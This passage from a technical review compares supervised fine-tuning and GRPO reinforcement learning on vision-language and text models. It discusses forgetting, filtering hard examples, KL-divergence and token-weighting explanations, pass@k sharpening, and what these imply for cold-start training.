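| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

The model learned the original task as well from the hard examples as from the medium ones, but training on the hard examples lowered its score on artistic pictures by 14 points. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so some of the "hard" photographs may show objects that the model recognised but called by another name. SFT on those photographs would teach the model which names to use but little about the objects.

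In the main comparison, SFT and GRPO used the full training set, and two further versions used SFT on a filtered set. The table averages the four out-of-distribution tests, two for each task:

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first 400 examples | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT on everything | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO on everything | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium questions | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium questions | 59.4 | 61.1 |

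(The paper prints 62.1 for the last 7B result, but the four scores behind it average 61.1.)

SFT can match RL here once the hard examples are removed, and it took a third to a fifth of the time. But the best SFT version also trained on easy questions, which GRPO ignores, so the harm from hard examples is a better explanation than any special benefit from medium ones. The first row also shows that GRPO improved on the starting model by about half a point while ordinary SFT lost more than a point, so most of the gap between them comes from SFT's decline.

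The result varies more across setups than the averages show. When the 3B model drew boxes, GRPO beat both filtered versions of SFT on both unfamiliar tests. Most runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. When Lu and Feng trained all the weights of the 7B model, GRPO and SFT on medium questions scored within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNet-R, and unfiltered SFT scored 18 points lower.

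Another experiment was closer to a cold start because it used reasoning traces. The larger model GLM-4.5 wrote solutions to 6,400 school questions in mathematics and science. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7B model scored 55.3 after SFT on the medium questions, 53.9 after SFT on all of them and 53.1 after GRPO. GRPO didn't use GLM-4.5's solutions, so only the difference between the two SFT scores isolates the effect of filtering. The experiment didn't apply RL after SFT, so it doesn't show whether filtered traces make a better cold start.

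### Learning from the model's own text

Another explanation is that the answers used for training come from different sources. In RL, the model trains on answers it has just generated, which were already likely outputs. SFT trains it to reproduce answers from another source, which may disrupt more of what it learned earlier.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2025) tested this with a task that was new to the model. Qwen2.5-VL had to give the correct order of nine shuffled tiles cut from a photograph. Before training, neither the 3B nor the 7B model solved any of the 100 test puzzles. GPT-4o also solved none. After 27,360 steps of GRPO, the 3B model solved 66% and the 7B model 75%.

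SFT reached similar accuracy in far fewer steps. The team tried three kinds of SFT data: the correct order alone, the order with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and correct answers written by the GRPO-trained model. These are the 7B results on the puzzles and on four older skills:

| Training | Steps | Puzzles | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Reading documents (DocVQA) | General questions (MMStar) | Is an object present? (POPE) |
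|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 62.8 | 86.2 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 64.4 | 86.0 |
| SFT on answers alone | 400 | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 59.1 | 74.1 |
| SFT on GRPO's answers | 3,000 | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 60.4 | 83.1 |

With only 100 puzzles, differences of a few points in the puzzle column are not meaningful. The differences in old skills are much larger and vary with the source of the text.

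Some of this forgetting is a change in answer format. Guessing would score about 25% on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. The team found the same problem on RefCOCO, where the model often replied with a bare list of numbers, as it would for a jigsaw puzzle, instead of a labelled box. The model may therefore still be able to locate objects in images.

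Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training data matters more than the algorithm. Their comparison supports this, with two reservations. First, GPT-4o couldn't solve the puzzles, so it wrote its reasoning after being told the answer, and its traces may be poor as well as unfamiliar. Second, SFT on GRPO's answers still lost 8.6 points on RefCOCO, while GRPO itself lost 0.6. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain some of the difference.

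In a further test, the team stopped GRPO after a fifth of its training, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of puzzles. They took the reasoning it had written, replaced its final answers with the correct ones, and fine-tuned the original model on the result. The 7B version solved 79% of puzzles and scored 86.0 on RefCOCO, better than SFT on the finished GRPO model's answers. Most of those traces had originally led to a wrong answer, so they can't have shown the model how to solve the puzzle. They seem to help because they are text that the model would write anyway.

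The team's theoretical argument starts from a single training step. Let $u$ be a new training example and $v$ an example of something the model already knows. If the step raises the log-probability of $u$ with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of $v$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(v)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u)$$

The dot product is symmetric, so learning $u$ helps or harms $v$ exactly as much as learning $v$ would help or harm $u$. If a model assigns a new text high probability, its earlier training presumably raised that probability, and training on the text should in turn reinforce the earlier knowledge. This last step assumes that the dot products have stayed roughly the same since pre-training, for which the paper gives only indirect evidence. A text can also be likely because of one part of the earlier training and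 still conflict with another.

### The KL argument

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that forgetting depends on how close the fine-tuned model's answers on the new task stay to the original model's, measured by KL divergence. They argue that, among all the ways to solve a task, RL tends to find one that stays close to the original model.

The core of the argument takes one line. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $S$ the set of correct answers to a question, and $q$ any model that always answers correctly. Then

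$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log\pi_0(S)$$

The last term is fixed. The other term can't be negative, and it is zero only if $q$ equals $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$, the original model restricted to its correct answers. So the closest perfect model drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions.

Suppose the original model gives solution A with probability 0.4, solution B with probability 0.1 and wrong answers with probability 0.5. Of the models that are always right, the closest to the original gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, at a divergence of 0.69. A model that perfectly imitates a teacher who always writes B is also always right, but its divergence from the original is 2.30.

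Sampling answers and keeping the correct ones produces exactly this closest model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods (the family that includes GRPO) also converge to it, but their proof assumes a convex family of models, and neural networks do not form one. The proof also concerns the divergence from the new model to the old one, whereas in their experiments the divergence from the old model to the new one best predicted forgetting.

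Most of the evidence comes from text experiments, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method and no KL penalty in RL. At equal accuracy on the new task, RL caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The one test with a multimodal model trained OpenVLA, a robot model, to pick up a can in a simulator. RL again did less damage to the model's existing ability to open and close drawers.

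A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a very small network that sorts pictures of digits into odd and even, and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%, which is a further reason for caution about inferring a model's behaviour from how much its layers changed.

The most direct test also used the small network, whose task is simple enough to calculate the labels that solve it with the least divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This supports the view that RL protects against forgetting only through the solution it reaches.

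RL also differs from SFT by learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. To find out which difference matters, the team compared four methods on the text-only science questions. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on outside text, and one method in each pair included wrong answers. Models trained on their own answers forgot less, and including wrong answers made little difference. None of these studies repeated the comparison on a vision-language model, though the jigsaw results suggest the same conclusion.

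### The weight on surprising tokens

Even with identical text, SFT and RL would update the model differently. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show this by writing the SFT gradient in the form of a policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient of each sampled answer by its reward. For a question $x$ with reference answer $y^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\;\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

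The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ acts as a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the reference and 0 for anything else, including a correct answer that is worded differently. The fraction is an extra weight that ordinary RL doesn't have. If the model would write the reference once in a thousand tries, the weight is 1,000.

Wu and colleagues argue that such large weights make SFT unstable, but the equation alone doesn't show this. SFT never samples from the model, and an answer with a weight of 1,000 would appear in only one in a thousand samples, so its low probability cancels its large weight. The equation does show that SFT gives far more weight to text the model is unlikely to produce than RL on the same reward does.

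An answer of a single token makes the difference easy to calculate. If the model gives the target token probability $p$, SFT pushes up that token's raw score (its logit) with strength $1-p$. A policy gradient pushes it up with strength $p(1-p)$:

| Probability of the target | Push from SFT | Push from a policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
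| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

SFT makes the largest updates on targets the model is least likely to produce, whereas RL makes the largest updates when success and failure are equally likely and very small ones when either is nearly certain. For one-token answers, this is the same explanation as Lu and Feng's. It also fits their findings that hard examples produced the largest gradients during SFT and that a training set with just 5% hard examples lowered the ImageNet-R score by 3.7 points.

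Wu's team proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's SFT loss by the model's current probability for that token. This turns the middle column of the table into the right-hand one. On text-only mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 15.9 before training, 18.0 after SFT and 31.6 after DFT.

The theory doesn't fully account for that success. The equation applies to whole answers, which implies weighting each answer by its total probability. Doing so gave an average of 15.8, no better than before training, and only the token-by-token version worked well.

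In another text-only test, the data came from the model's own correct answers. Ordinary SFT on them scored 24.0, GRPO 32.0 and DFT 35.4. SFT and DFT trained on the same text, so its source can't explain the 11-point gap between them. At least for learning new mathematics, the weighting itself affects the result.

The effect was much smaller with images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 35.7 on MathVerse after SFT and 37.5 after DFT, and DFT's gains over SFT were 1.3 points on MathVision and 0.4 on WeMath. These are new benchmarks in a familiar subject, so the results provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar kinds of image.

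DFT also has a predictable weakness in teaching new facts. On a test of factual knowledge, SFT raised a text model's accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Facts that are new to the model consist of tokens to which it assigns low probability, and DFT gives those tokens little weight in training.

### Sharpening or new ability

The explanations so far concern what RL leaves intact. Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes its existing solutions more likely, which is called sharpening.

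The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0%. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained model only one.

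*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts per problem, but that the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. One RL-trained model also gave answers that its base model was already likely to produce, though that check covered only two problems.

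By contrast, a Qwen model trained with SFT on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored higher than its base model at every value of $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that, unlike current RL methods, imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning.

For the visual test, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams, and tested it on MathVista and MathVision. Again the original model overtook the trained one. Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, since a model that guesses a number correctly 2% of the time will pass 92% of problems within 128 attempts. The team therefore removed multiple-choice questions and read the answers to some of the hardest remaining problems. For each model, seven of eight problems had at least one properly reasoned solution, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

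Geometry3K may also be a poor test for new visual skills, since Ye and colleagues found that most of a 7B model's gain on it didn't depend on training with the diagrams. On their own plots, which the model does have to look at, the untrained model could already answer at least 93% of the training questions correctly in at least one of 16 attempts. RL may only have made those successes reliable, and the team didn't run a pass@k test that could show whether this was the case.

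The jigsaw study is harder to explain as sharpening. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, so a model guessing at random has a 0.07% chance of solving a given puzzle within 256 attempts, yet GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy to 75%. Zhang's team didn't measure pass@k for the original models either, but GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model placed tiles at close to chance accuracy, so the smaller models probably weren't much better.

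GRPO could start from zero because the reward gave partial credit for every tile in the right place. In about 96% of groups of four random guesses, the guesses differ in how many tiles they place correctly, so nearly every group provided a training signal. If only complete solutions had earned credit, guessing would have produced roughly one success in the entire run. With partial credit, the model could build on the single tiles it sometimes placed correctly until it could place all nine.

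One can still call each of those small steps sharpening, but the result rules out the stronger claim that RL can't solve problems beyond the original model's practical reach. It also suggests that RL can solve such problems when the reward gives credit for partial progress and training is long enough. The 7B run took about 2,200 GPU-hours, compared with 4 to 12 for the SFT runs.

The reply *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports mixed results for text-only agents that search for information. RL added nothing on ordinary mathematics, in agreement with Yue's team. On questions where one search depends on the result of another, the RL model could solve a net four more problems than the original model, while a model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations could solve a net four fewer. The paper attributes the gain to RL's ability to combine steps that the original model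 already takes occasionally. The study covers one 7B model and 200 training problems, and a difference of four problems is small.

That second result also qualifies the finding by Yue et al. that learning from a much stronger reasoner widened the range of problems a model could solve. Learning from expert searches narrowed that range, so SFT on text from outside the model doesn't necessarily add ability.

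### What the explanations predict for a cold start

The sharpening explanation gives the clearest reason to expect a cold start to help. If RL mostly strengthens solutions that the model sometimes finds, the ones it never finds have to come from a teacher. The benefit should then be largest when the teacher can produce solutions that the student can't, and it should disappear if SFT makes the student's answers too uniform. Aphale and Liu's overtrained coding models fit the second prediction, because their answers were nearly identical and left few differences for RL to reinforce.

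According to the KL argument, RL stays near the model it starts from. After a cold start, RL starts from the fine-tuned model, so it has no particular tendency to restore what SFT damaged. The argument therefore predicts that a cold start will do harm, mainly to old skills and performance on unfamiliar inputs. This agrees with the medical experiments, where models with a cold start remained worse on images from new sources even after RL. It fits less well with *Open Vision Reasoner*, where RL recovered much of the loss on some visual tests. The argument also predicts less harm when the teacher and student write alike, as Yu's comparison of teachers found.

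Removing hard examples from the cold-start data protects generalisation but gives up much of the reason for having a cold start. A cold start helps RL by turning questions that the model never solves into questions that it sometimes solves, and worked solutions to those questions are the hard examples that did the most damage in Lu and Feng's experiments. That damage came mostly from short labels, however, and a full reasoning trace may make a hard question less harmful to learn from.

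The weighting of rare tokens creates a similar conflict. If this weighting causes the harm, a cold start should do most harm when its traces are least like the student's own writing. Chen's team deliberately chose such traces for the small cold starts that lowered its scores. But a new tool command also consists of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so DFT might protect a model that already knows the format and fail to teach one that doesn't. Wu's team didn't follow DFT with RL, so the value of DFT as a cold start is unknown.

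The teacher is the hardest choice because the closeness explanation favours one that resembles the student, while the sharpening explanation favours one that knows more. The jigsaw data may satisfy both, because it combines the student's own reasoning from early GRPO training with corrected answers from outside. Training on this data taught the model the puzzle and preserved most of its old skills. However, Zhang's team used it as the final stage of training. Testing whether it also works as a cold start would require a further round of RL and a comparison with RL from the original model.
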